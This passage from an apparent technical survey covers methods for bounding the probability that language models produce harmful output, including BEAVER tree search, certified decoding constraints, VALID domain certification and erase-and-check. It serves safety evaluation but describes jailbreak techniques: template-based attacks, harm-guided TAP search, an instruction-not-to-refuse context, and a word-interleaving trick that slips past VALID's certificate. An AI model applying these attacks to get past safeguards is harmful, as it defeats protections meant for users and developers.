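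Widening the tree does not always change the result much. For two-token continuations from Gemma-2B with α = 0.9, Gross and colleagues raised the limit k from 9 to 32,000. The tree grew from 499 to 9,637 states, but the probability of a continuation that leans male rose only from 0.004 to 0.005. This suggests that a small tree can be enough for common words in very short texts. It is much weaker evidence about harmful answers, which may depend on an improbable early token and become apparent only dozens of tokens later.

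### Measuring harm within an attacker's budget

Kapoor and colleagues call their version of the method bounded continuation analysis. It expands all partial responses of the same length together, so the number of successive rounds of computation grows with the length of the response rather than with the number of branches. The tree can still double in size at every step when k is 2.

To cover attackers who change the prompt, Kapoor and colleagues define generative-attack susceptibility. If an attacker has tried the original prompt x₀ and q altered versions of it, the susceptibility is

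GAS(q) = max B(x), over x in {x₀, x₁, …, x_q},

where B(x) is the harmful total in the truncated tree for prompt x. The measure can only rise as the budget q grows. When q is zero, it is just the harmful total of the original prompt.

Choosing the worst prompt this way doesn't invalidate the result as long as each B(x) is a sound bound, because the largest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound on the largest harm probability. This is an advantage over sampling, where someone who runs many tests and reports the most striking one has to correct the confidence level.

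The last column of the table below shows how often sampling found at least one harmful response to a request under any of the 18 jailbreak templates.

| Model | Harmful total, plain request | Highest harmful total, 18 templates | Requests with a harmful sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

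Kapoor and colleagues argue that the sampled result hides differences between models because three of them score 100%. The scores are this high partly because a request counts if even one sample under any template is harmful, and each request gets 1,800 samples, 100 for each of 18 templates. The average share of harmful samples would also have distinguished the models. The harmful totals are still useful for choosing where to attack. Picking the template with the highest total for each request made harmful samples 2.6 to 7.4 times as common as picking a template at random.

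Because the judge sees at most eight tokens, the harmful totals are lower bounds only on the probability that it labels the opening of a response harmful. In the toy model, a judge that labelled Comply harmful as soon as it appeared would count the branch's full probability of 0.05, although only 0.030 leads to a harmful answer.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on TAP, an existing adaptive attack in which a language model writes several versions of a prompt, discards the weaker ones and develops the rest. Standard TAP uses a judge's score to decide which versions to keep. They compared this with using the harmful total, over 120 runs per model. They also tested using the harmful total to choose the one prompt that the attack returns.

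| Model | Judge guides the search and picks the prompt | Harmful total guides, judge picks | Harmful total guides and picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% |

Searches guided by the harmful total did better than judge-guided searches on three of the four models and found some jailbreaks that the judge-guided searches missed. For the DeepSeek model, at least one of the two searches succeeded in 81.7% of runs. But when the harmful total also picked the final prompt, the success rate fell by between two fifths and three fifths. The comparison favours the judge, because the same judge decides whether an attack has succeeded and so cannot overlook a success. Even so, the attack often had a working prompt and returned another with more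 harmful probability in the first eight tokens.

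## Accounting for all of the probability

A partial search gives only a lower bound on harm because it leaves out the branches it hasn't examined. But all the responses to a prompt have a total probability of one, so anyone can work out how much probability the search has not yet labelled. This remainder is the unresolved mass, and it provides an upper bound:

harm found ≤ H(x) ≤ harm found + unresolved mass.

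The true value equals the lower bound if every unresolved response is harmless, and the upper bound if every one is harmful. The upper bound is also one minus the total probability of the responses found to be harmless, as in the earlier argument about a list of safe responses.

Suppose a search of the toy prompt x1 at temperature 1 always continues the most probable unfinished response.

| Runs of the model | Text continued | Responses labelled | Unresolved mass | Interval for harm |
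|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 1 | empty response | none | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 2 | Refuse (0.95) | plain refusal, harmless (0.931) | 0.069 | [0, 0.069] |
| 3 | Comply (0.05) | one harmful (0.030), one harmless (0.020) | 0.019 | [0.030, 0.049] |
| 4 | Refuse, "but" (0.019) | one harmful (0.019) | 0 | exactly 0.049 |

A search that looked for harm would probably have continued Comply right after the first run. After two runs, its interval would have been [0.030, 0.980] instead of [0, 0.069]. It would have proved that harm is possible but not ruled out that almost every response is harmful, because it would not have examined what follows Refuse.

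The tool that Gross and colleagues built sends all the probability discarded from its truncated trees to one extra state, which gives the number needed for an upper bound. The same three researchers later added that bound. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) proves that the true probability lies between the total found in the tree and that total plus the discarded probability. They drop tokens with a probability below 0.5% and paths with a probability below 0.01%, and they stop at 20 tokens. Their tool can narrow the interval by going back to expand the discarded branches that carry the most probability.

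They tested the method on a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps and has a vocabulary of only 53 tokens. One version of the model scored 100% on its test set but gave more than 9% of its probability to plans that greedy decoding never selects.

### How BEAVER searches the tree

BEAVER applies this accounting to general-purpose language models. It stores partial responses in a token trie, a tree in which responses with the same opening share a path, so the model never has to process the same opening twice. The leaves form the frontier. Each leaf is an unfinished response, a complete response without a label, or a complete response labelled harmful or harmless.

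The search works as follows:

1. It starts with the empty response, which has probability one.
2. It selects the most probable unresolved leaf.
3. If the leaf is unfinished, it runs the network once on that text, which is called a forward pass, and adds a new leaf for each possible next token.
4. If the leaf is complete, the harm oracle labels it, and its probability moves from the unresolved mass to the harmful or harmless total.
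5. It stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes.

Step 3 doesn't change the bounds, because the new leaves have the same total probability as the old one. Each label in step 4 raises the lower bound on harm or reduces the upper bound, so the interval can only narrow. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that both bounds are correct after every step, so an evaluator can stop the search at any time and still have a valid result.

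A vocabulary may have 150,000 tokens, and adding all of them at every step would make the trie unmanageable. BEAVER therefore adds only likely tokens. In the main experiments, it added at most 500 per step, taken from the top 99% of the probability. It also limits the size of the frontier by dropping the least probable unfinished responses. BEAVER keeps the dropped probability, or pruned mass, in the upper bound on harm for the rest of the search, and doesn't rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens. If the toy search had pruned "but", its final bounds would have been [0.030, 0.049], which are wider than necessary but still correct.

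The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved leaf, not the width of the interval. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a made-up model that responds with a shell command when asked to list files. The oracle labels a response harmful if it deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. With a tolerance of ε = 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight forward passes and bounds the probability of harm between 0.09 and 0.42. Each unresolved leaf has a probability of at most 0.08, but their total probability is 0.33, which is the width of the interval.

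If every continuation of a harmful opening is also harmful, BEAVER can label the opening immediately. In the file example, it can label a response harmful as soon as the delete command appears. This saves three of the eight forward passes and raises the lower bound from 0.09 to 0.17.

### Why the most probable leaf comes first

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that by selecting the most probable leaf, BEAVER reaches tolerance ε in the fewest forward passes possible for a search of its kind. It needs exactly one pass for each unfinished response with a probability above ε.

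The proof relies on the fact that adding a token never makes a response more probable. Every opening of a member of E(ε) is therefore also in E(ε). A search that always takes the most probable leaf expands every member of E(ε), in descending order of probability, before any other response, and then stops. If another search stops without expanding some member s, then either s or one of its openings is still a leaf. That leaf has a probability of at least P(s | x), which is above ε, so the search hasn't reached the tolerance.

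The theorem also limits how much computation the search needs. Each run produces at most one unfinished response of any given length, so fewer than 1/ε unfinished responses of that length can have a probability above ε. If responses have at most L tokens, the search needs fewer than L/ε forward passes, which is fewer than 32,000 for L = 32 and ε = 0.001.

However, the theorem does not prove that BEAVER gives the narrowest interval for a given budget. Suppose that after the first forward pass a response begins with A (probability 0.55) or B (probability 0.45), and that B always ends immediately while A continues in several directions. BEAVER expands A next and finds no complete response to label, so the interval remains [0, 1]. Expanding B would have resolved 45% of the probability. BEAVER's choice is still better by the theorem's measure, because its largest unresolved leaf is 0.45 instead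 of 0.55.

The theorem compares only searches that expand one unfinished response per forward pass. A search could expand several per pass by guessing likely continuations because, as in the work on memorised texts, one pass over a longer text gives the next-token probabilities at every position. The theorem also leaves out methods that use the network's weights to analyse many responses together. It counts only forward passes, not the time spent labelling responses, which can be longer than the time spent running the model.

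Wadhwa and colleagues found that BEAVER's rule needed fewer forward passes than two alternatives. Choosing leaves at random in proportion to their probability took 2.2 to 2.4 times as many passes on toxicity and 1.4 times as many on code. Favouring branches where the search had already found violations took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. In one test on code, this second alternative proved 73 prompts to be mostly harmless, compared with BEAVER's 54, but used 30% more passes.

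### Results on privacy, code and toxicity

The experiments changed considerably between versions of the paper. The third version tests five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people's email addresses, taken from the archive of the energy company Enron, and asks for a sixth person's. A response is harmful if it contains any of 3,294 known addresses.
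- In the insecure code task, the model continues a C or C++ program that stops just before a line known to be insecure. A static analyser labels the result.
- In the toxicity task, the model completes a sentence chosen to provoke offensive language. A classifier called Detoxify scores every opening of the response, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as harmful.

Each prompt also includes a system prompt with jailbreak instructions. The token limit is 16 for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random for each task. They call a prompt risky if its harm probability is proven to be above 10% and safe if it is proven to be at most 10%. A prompt remains open if the interval is too wide to decide. The table shows the risky, safe and open prompts for three of the models.

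| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |

The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was far from the safest, with 155 risky prompts on code and 279 on toxicity. BEAVER resolved most privacy prompts with 15 to 26 forward passes, because email addresses are short and models put most of their probability on a few of them. Between 41% and 49% of the code prompts in the table remained unresolved, even after an average of over 1,000 passes.

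Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, but one server handled 32 prompts at a time, so a whole run of 300 prompts averaged less than five seconds per prompt. Running the model took 90% of the time on code, while on toxicity 73% went to the classifier, which had to score every node of the trie.

The paper mainly compares BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws random responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the harmful or harmless total. The sampling verifier's bounds are as certain as BEAVER's. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, BEAVER certifies up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky while using fewer forward passes. The difference was even larger for Qwen3-30B on toxicity, where BEAVER certified 93 prompts as risky and sampling certified 4, so the 7.6 figure probably combines several models. For the same model on code, BEAVER certified 97 and sampling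 95. On privacy, the two methods agreed almost completely, but sampling needed about 13 times as many passes.

BEAVER's advantage in finding risky prompts is therefore largest on toxicity. This is probably partly because it can count a whole branch as soon as an offensive word appears. The published sampling algorithm counts only complete responses, each of which is one wording among many. A sampler that also stopped at the offensive word could count the same branches.

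The sampling verifier is also weaker than simply counting harmful responses in a sample, if 95% confidence is enough. On the first 50 toxicity prompts, it used an average of 2,147 forward passes per prompt for Gemma-3-12B, enough to generate at least 67 responses. BEAVER proved that the average harm probability on these prompts was at least 0.70. If 70% of 67 responses are harmful, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is above 0.5, so counting would have shown a typical prompt to be risky. The sampling verifier proved only 8 of the 50 prompts risky.

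### Comparison with a search for harm

Wadhwa and colleagues also reimplemented the search by Nazeri and colleagues, which follows a harm direction in the model's activations. They ran it on 50 prompts per task and allowed it as many forward passes on each prompt as BEAVER had used. The table again shows risky, safe and open prompts.

| Task and model | BEAVER | Sampling verifier | Search for harm |
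|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 19 / 10 / 21 | 17 / 5 / 28 | 12 / 0 / 38 |
| Code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 / 11 / 21 | 17 / 9 / 24 | 13 / 0 / 37 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 / 22 / 20 | 2 / 20 / 28 | 6 / 0 / 44 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 / 0 / 3 | 8 / 0 / 42 | 20 / 0 / 30 |

The search for harm can never prove a prompt safe because it gives no upper bound below one on the probability of harm. It also found fewer risky prompts than BEAVER in every row, even though scoring its branches took up to 1.8 times as many forward passes.

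But harm is common on these prompts, and a 10% threshold favors a method that follows the most probable responses. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for models that nearly always refuse, for which its lower bounds are often below one in a million. With ε = 0.001, BEAVER would have stopped before reaching responses that rare and reported a lower bound of zero. The comparison does not cover such models, so the two searches may well be complementary. An evaluator could also use both on the same tree, since the bounds are valid in any search order.

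### Certificates over many jailbreaks

The 300 prompts for each task are random draws from a larger set, so the results also support a statement about that set. For the privacy task, Wadhwa and colleagues combined each of 50 requests with 200 jailbreak contexts, giving 10,000 prompts. They built each context by taking a template that presents the request as legitimate and randomly inserting sentences, such as an instruction not to refuse.

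BEAVER classifies each sampled prompt, and the Clopper-Pearson method then gives an interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole set. The lower limits for privacy ranged from 42.6% to 48.2% across the models. So, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the contexts make a leak more than 10% likely for each model. The lower limits for toxicity ranged from 13.8% for Qwen3-4B to 90.3% for Gemma-3-12B. Raising the confidence to 99% reduced the lower limits by only one or two percentage points.

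This certificate is stronger than one based on a single sampled response per prompt because it shows how widely the risk is spread. An average harm probability of 5% could come from a few prompts that always cause harm or from many that rarely do. This certificate counts the prompts whose harm probability is above a threshold. The classification of each prompt is certain, so only the generalization from the 300 prompts to the whole set depends on chance.

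The upper limits apply to the share of prompts that BEAVER would classify as risky, but an open prompt may also be risky. For Qwen2.5-14B, BEAVER classified 162 privacy prompts as risky and left 52 open. The published upper limit is 59.7%, but counting the open prompts as risky would raise it to about 76%. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on the true share of risky prompts has to use the higher figure.

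### Answers that follow a reasoning chain

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain can take so many forms that searching the whole text is infeasible. Wadhwa and colleagues instead draw a chain at random, keep it fixed and apply BEAVER to the answer alone. The bounds are certain for that chain, and repeating this with other chains gives statistical evidence about the prompt.

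The researchers used this method to test whether a safe chain leads to a safe answer. They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task. A chain counts as safe for toxicity if its last three paragraphs state a refusal, and for code if its last code draft passes the static analyser.

| Model | Task | Safe chains | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
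| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Insecure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Insecure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

On toxicity, the answers mostly follow the chains. After chains that did not refuse, more than half of the answers were risky. The researchers suggest that the high figures for code come from incomplete drafts rather than from models reasoning one way and acting another. In the cases they inspected, the draft in the chain passed the analyser because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. Even so, a monitor that reads only the chain would miss the risk.

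The result for one chain may not hold for another. With the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Ten prompts per task are too few to estimate how often this happens in general.

### What counts as safe

In these experiments, a prompt can count as safe and still produce a harmful response one time in ten. A service that received such a prompt 1,000 times a day could give up to 100 harmful answers without contradicting the certificate. The threshold suits the paper's main purpose of finding prompts with a substantial risk, but meeting it is very far from showing that a model cannot cause harm.

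The length limit further narrows what the result covers. Harm that begins after the 32nd token does not count, so a toxic remark at the end of a polite paragraph would be missed. The limit matters little for privacy, since 16 tokens are enough for every address on the list, or for the code task, where the insecure line normally comes first. A limit of 32 tokens would work poorly for dangerous instructions, which often follow a disclaimer.

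The main results used temperature 1. Wadhwa and colleagues also repeated some tests under narrower decoding rules, this time rescaling the probabilities as deployed software would. The results for Qwen3-4B on code were as follows.

| Decoding rule | Risky / safe / open | Average width of the interval | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 103 / 53 / 144 | 0.248 | 1,134 |
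| Temperature 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 0.042 | 531 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 0.011 | 305 |
| Greedy | 85 / 215 / 0 | 0 | 27 |

Most of the prompts that were open at temperature 1 turned out to be safe under the narrower decoding rules. The number of risky prompts barely changed except under greedy decoding, where the harm probability is either zero or one. If a developer always uses the same decoding rule, certifying the model under that rule is more relevant and takes less computation than certifying it at temperature 1.

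The algorithm is deterministic, but repeating the same test changed the classification of three to six of the 300 prompts. The researchers attribute this to small variations in the probabilities that the server returned. The proof guarantees that BEAVER adds up these probabilities correctly, but not that the server will return the same ones each time, so a classification near the 10% threshold can change between runs.

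### Why unresolved mass grows with length and entropy

The toy search could finish after four runs because x1 has only four responses. In a real tree, the small probabilities that a search leaves aside at each step add up, as they do in the truncated trees. If they total 0.001 per step, a search that follows a single refusal for 500 tokens still has 39% of the probability left to examine.

Most responses also have more than one natural wording. *Entropy* measures this variety. It is the average of −ln P(y | x) over the model's responses, so it is high when the probability is spread over many of them. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) converts entropy into a branching factor:

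B = exp(entropy / N),

where N is the number of tokens. A model with branching factor B has about as much variety as a tree that splits into B equally likely branches at every step. Such a tree has Bᴺ complete responses, each with a probability of 1/Bᴺ. Even when the model is nearly certain of each token, this number grows rapidly with length.

| Branching factor | 32 tokens | 128 tokens | 500 tokens |
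|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21 | 200,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.2 | 340 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10³⁹ |
| 1.5 | 430,000 | 3.5 × 10²² | 10⁸⁸ |

A search with ε = 0.001 stops once its leaves have probabilities below 0.001. At a branching factor of 1.2, the probability of a typical response falls below 0.001 after 38 tokens. If all responses are longer than that, the search may stop before labelling any typical response. Nearly all the probability then remains unresolved, and the upper bound stays close to one.

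Real trees are less regular than this. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions sharply concentrates the probability on fewer continuations early in a response. This helps a search because the first words of a refusal may need few branches, but the rest of the refusal can still vary. In the experiment on reasoning chains, Qwen3-30B-Thinking decided to refuse 301 times on toxicity, yet BEAVER could prove only one of the resulting answer distributions safe. Wadhwa and colleagues explain that a refusal can continue in many ways, each with a probability below ε. This variation in wording, rather than any harm found by the search, kept the upper bound high.

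Spieker and colleagues varied the amount of training data for their manufacturing model while keeping its vocabulary and architecture the same, which isolates the effect of entropy. The version trained on 1% of the data was uncertain about many steps, and its trees averaged 934 states. The average fell to 55 with 5% of the data and to 16 with 10%.

### The cost of one in a million

To prove that the harm probability is at most one in a million, a search has to find harmless responses with a total probability of at least 0.999999. The settings used for BEAVER make this impossible, because pruning alone discarded an average probability of about 0.02 on code and toxicity, which is 20,000 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the search could leave out a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at each step for a 32-token response, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a 500-token response.

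Wadhwa and colleagues measured what greater precision costs by running Qwen3-4B with three tolerances and a much larger budget.

| Tolerance | Width on code | Forward passes on code | Width on toxicity | Forward passes on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

On code, making the tolerance ten times smaller took about five times as many forward passes but narrowed the interval by less than 40%. If this rate continued, reaching a width of one in a million would take about 10²² forward passes for an average prompt. This extrapolation is far too long to be a forecast, and prompts with very predictable answers would need far fewer passes. But no plausible improvement in hardware would make 10²² passes per prompt feasible. On toxicity, the width shrinks even more slowly.

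Sampling takes much less computation here. Establishing the same upper bound at 95% confidence requires 3 million sampled responses, all of them harmless. At 32 tokens each, that is 96 million forward passes, which is a lot for one prompt but feasible for a large developer. An evaluator who needs a very low upper bound for a model that samples freely will usually have to accept a small chance that the bound is wrong.

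Proving whether a model can produce harmful output takes less computation when the decoding rule leaves few possible responses. With greedy decoding, BEAVER needed an average of 27 forward passes per code prompt to prove either that harm always occurs within the length limit or that it never does. For the 215 safe prompts, the model cannot produce harmful output within that limit as long as the prompt and the model's computations stay exactly the same.

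## Proofs that cover every possible prompt

BEAVER's proofs under greedy decoding are exact, but each one covers a single prompt, and an attacker can choose another. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the number of prompts that are exactly 1,000 tokens long is

128,256¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁵¹⁰⁸.

No computer could try more than a vanishing fraction of them, so a proof about all prompts has to reason about them in bulk, without running the model on each one. It has to establish a limit on the worst prompt:

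H(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x.

For a general assistant, this statement is often false, and therefore unprovable, for any useful ε. Many models will repeat text the user supplies, and the jailbreak templates that Kapoor and colleagues tried often worked on models that refuse plain requests. The proofs that do cover every prompt are mostly about a modified system, in which simple software checks or restricts what the network generates, and they rely only on that software.

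### Forbidding strings during decoding

Constrained decoding is the simplest such change. Before choosing each token, the software removes every token that would complete a forbidden string, then rescales the probabilities of the rest, as top-k and top-p sampling do. The response starts empty and no step can add a forbidden string, so the finished response cannot contain one. This proof does not depend on the prompt or the network's weights, so it covers all 10⁵¹⁰⁸ prompts and still holds if the developer retrains the model.

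The software has to compare characters instead of token numbers, because a model can spell the same word with different tokens. It must also always allow the end token, or a response could reach a point where every next token is forbidden.

On the toy prompt x1, forbidding "but" forces the response to stop after "Refuse", which lowers the harm probability from 0.049 to 0.030. Forbidding "Comply" as well lowers it to zero, because every harmful path passes through one of the two words. Forbidding "Comply" also removes the safe answer that sometimes follows it.

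In real language, the same harmful meaning can be expressed in many ways. If constrained decoding forbade the three chemical names that Nazeri and colleagues used as their harm oracle for Phi-4, the harm probability under that oracle would be exactly zero for every prompt. The model could still give the same instructions using chemical formulas, trade names, misspellings or another language. Likewise, a developer could forbid every email address on the list in BEAVER's privacy task, but the model could still write "at" and "dot" in place of the symbols. Forbidding more strings would block more of these variants, but also more harmless text.

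A developer can also allow only certain outputs. If a model can answer only "yes" or "no", an evaluator can read every possible response. But the meaning of a response still depends on the prompt. "Yes" is a dangerous answer to "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" The method is more convincing when a machine receives the output. If a grammar allows only database queries that read data, the model's queries cannot delete a record, because the database responds only to the form of the query.

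A filter on complete responses gives a guarantee of the same kind. If the software runs the harm oracle on each response and replaces the ones it flags with a refusal, the harm probability under that oracle is zero for every prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful responses that the oracle misses, or harm that someone could assemble from several responses that each pass.

### Limiting a model to one subject

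*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a method that limits the probability of whole responses without listing any strings. VALID is meant for assistants with a narrow purpose, such as a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. A large model L generates a candidate response to the prompt x. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the chatbot's subject, computes the probability of the same response without using the prompt.

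1. L draws a response y of N tokens, with probability L(y | x).
2. The software computes G(y), the probability that the guide model would have written y.
3. It returns y if L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), where k is a number that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise it discards y and tries again. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

The test in step 3 allows L to give each token, on average (using the geometric mean), up to 2ᵏ times the probability that G gives it.

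The proof considers one response y that an attacker wants. If the attacker's prompt makes L(y | x) larger than the limit, the software rejects y every time, so the user never receives it. If L(y | x) is within the limit, each attempt produces y with probability at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). Since there are at most T attempts, the complete system M satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), for every prompt x.

The right-hand side does not contain x, so anyone who has the guide model G can run it once on a specific text and obtain a limit that holds for every prompt, whatever its length.

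For example, let k = 5, so that 2ᵏ = 32, and let N = 20 and T = 1.

| Response | Average guide probability per token | G(y) | Limit on M(y \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a subject that G has never seen | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Ordinary answer on the right subject | 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰, which is no limit at all |

The second row has no limit because the chatbot should be free to give ordinary answers. In the first row, an attacker who asks the model to repeat the text word for word achieves nothing, because L(y | x) is then close to one, far above the limit, and the software rejects the response. Emde and colleagues point out the odd consequence that an attacker has to look for prompts that make the desired response less likely, until L proposes it rarely enough to pass the test.

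The proof requires L(y | x) to be the actual probability that the software draws y. If the software used greedy decoding but the test used the model's raw probabilities, the software could return the same response every time while the test treated it as rare, and the limit would be wrong. Top-k and top-p sampling cause a smaller error of the same kind unless the test uses the rescaled probabilities.

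### What the certificates cost

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects, with guide models far smaller than the models they restrict.

| Subject | Large model | Guide model | Texts outside the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, Bible passages and others |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million parameters | Other news topics, and the texts above |
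| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million parameters | General questions and answers |

They first set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of texts on the right subject. For all three subjects, 95% of the texts outside the subject then had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical system, they also compared each limit with the probability that the unrestricted model gave the text after an ordinary prompt. The limit was at least a million times lower for 99% of the texts, and about 10²⁴ times lower for the median text. This comparison probably understates the improvement, since an attacker could find prompts that make the unrestricted model more likely to produce the text.

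A developer would normally choose the limit first and then check how useful the model remains. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Emde and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the large model chose the right option and VALID accepted the full written answer supplied with the question.

| Limit for every text in the outside set | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
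| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The loss comes from correct medical answers to which the guide model assigns too low a probability. At the setting that best separates medical texts from others, VALID rejected 99% of the outside texts and only 1% of the medical ones. But the tightest certificates need a lower k, at which VALID rejects many plainly medical answers.

### Why a limit on each response is not a limit on harm

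The table's limits, like the thresholds that Lin and colleagues use, apply to single responses, not to their total, H(x). Emde and colleagues note that summing their limits over every forbidden response would give a limit on the total, but the set of forbidden responses is far too large to list and hard to describe. They therefore certify the worst single response in a finite test set.

They suggest that a service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year should aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That limit is right for one particular response, but not for a long list of them. The service receives about 315 million requests a year, so if its list contained 10,000 forbidden responses and each reached the limit, users could receive about 3,000 of them a year. Any harmful responses not on the list would add to that number.

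An attacker could exploit this gap by asking the model to put a random word after every word of its answer. In the example with k = 5, the guide gives each token of a harmful text an average probability of 0.001. If the model chooses each random word evenly from 1,000 words, half the tokens have a probability close to one and half have a probability of 0.001, so L's geometric mean is about 0.032. That is just under 32 times the guide's average, so VALID accepts the response. The same holds for all 10³⁰ versions of the 20-token answer. The certificate is correct, because each version has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰, but the user receives harmful text almost every time and only has to delete every second word.

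Whether this would work in practice depends on how evenly the model chooses its words and on the probabilities the guide assigns to them. If the guide gave the random words a much lower probability, the response would be rejected. But the proof alone doesn't rule out the scenario in this example, even when every single response has an extremely low limit on its probability.

The guide also ignores context by design. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot can sensibly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax returns, but the software might also accept that answer to a question about how often to shower. A small guide model may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. Emde and colleagues therefore claim that VALID can stop a model from discussing other subjects but probably can't align it. Dangerous medical advice is still medical text, so a health chatbot would need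 other protection against it.

These limits explain why the method suits narrow assistants. It needs a guide that assigns high probability to useful answers and very low probability to harmful ones. For a chatbot on one subject, a developer can create such a guide by training it only on that subject. A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, security and medicine, so its guide would have to learn them too. If the guide then gave a harmful chemistry text an average probability of 0.1 per token, the limit in the worked example would again be 1.3 × 10¹⁰ and exclude nothing.

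### Attacks close to a known prompt

An earlier method, erase-and-check, offers a guarantee for a general assistant, but the guarantee doesn't cover all prompts. Aounon Kumar and colleagues published the method in 2023 to protect a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. At the time, attackers were adding strings of apparent nonsense to harmful requests, which made models comply and could also cause the filter to make mistakes.

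Suppose the attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a request. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One version is the original request, so if the filter flags that request by itself, erase-and-check also blocks it with any added ending of up to 20 tokens. For each such request, this guarantee covers more than 10¹⁰² prompts, with 21 filter checks per prompt.

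The number of checks grows quickly when the extra tokens can be anywhere. For a 100-token prompt, allowing for three inserted tokens takes 166,751 checks, and allowing for 20 takes about 7 × 10²⁰. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would be lower because the 21 versions are nearly identical.

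The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, the result is a new prompt, and the filter isn't guaranteed to catch it. SmoothLLM, which followed within weeks, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the responses. Its guarantee also concerns added strings, and it assumes that an attack fails once enough of its characters have changed. Emde and colleagues contrast their certificates with this kind of work because VALID's limits hold for all inputs, not just those near a given one. VALID covers more prompts but is less informative about a general assistant, so it hasn't replaced the older approach.

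### Bounding the network layer by layer

All these methods treat the network as a black box. A proof could instead follow the calculation inside it and over-approximate the result of each layer. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, replaces every number with an interval certain to contain it. The lower end of a neuron's weighted sum combines the low ends of the inputs with positive weights and the high ends of those with negative weights. After the last layer, the interval contains every output the network could produce for the chosen set of inputs.

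The computed interval is always valid but can be far too wide. Suppose one layer copies a number x into two neurons and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The difference is always zero. But if x lies between 0 and 1, the method computes an interval from −1 to 1, because it doesn't record that the two copies are equal. These errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The technique suits small image classifiers because the usual question concerns tiny changes to one image, so the intervals start out narrow, and they pass through few layers. A claim about every prompt has to start with intervals that span the vectors of the whole vocabulary at every position. The attention layers of a transformer then score pairs of positions and convert the scores into weights with a softmax. If two positions can each have a score between −10 and 10, the weight of the first can be anything from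 0.000000002 to almost 1, which puts practically no limit on where the model attends. Once the bounds on the final logits are this wide, they allow every token at every step, and the upper bound on harm is one.

Interval bound propagation can fail to certify even a tiny network. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, trained a network with 129 parameters (two inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output). The output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method could certify this for a smaller square covering 49% of that region, but not for one covering 64%. For the whole region, it proved only that the output was at least 0.0002.

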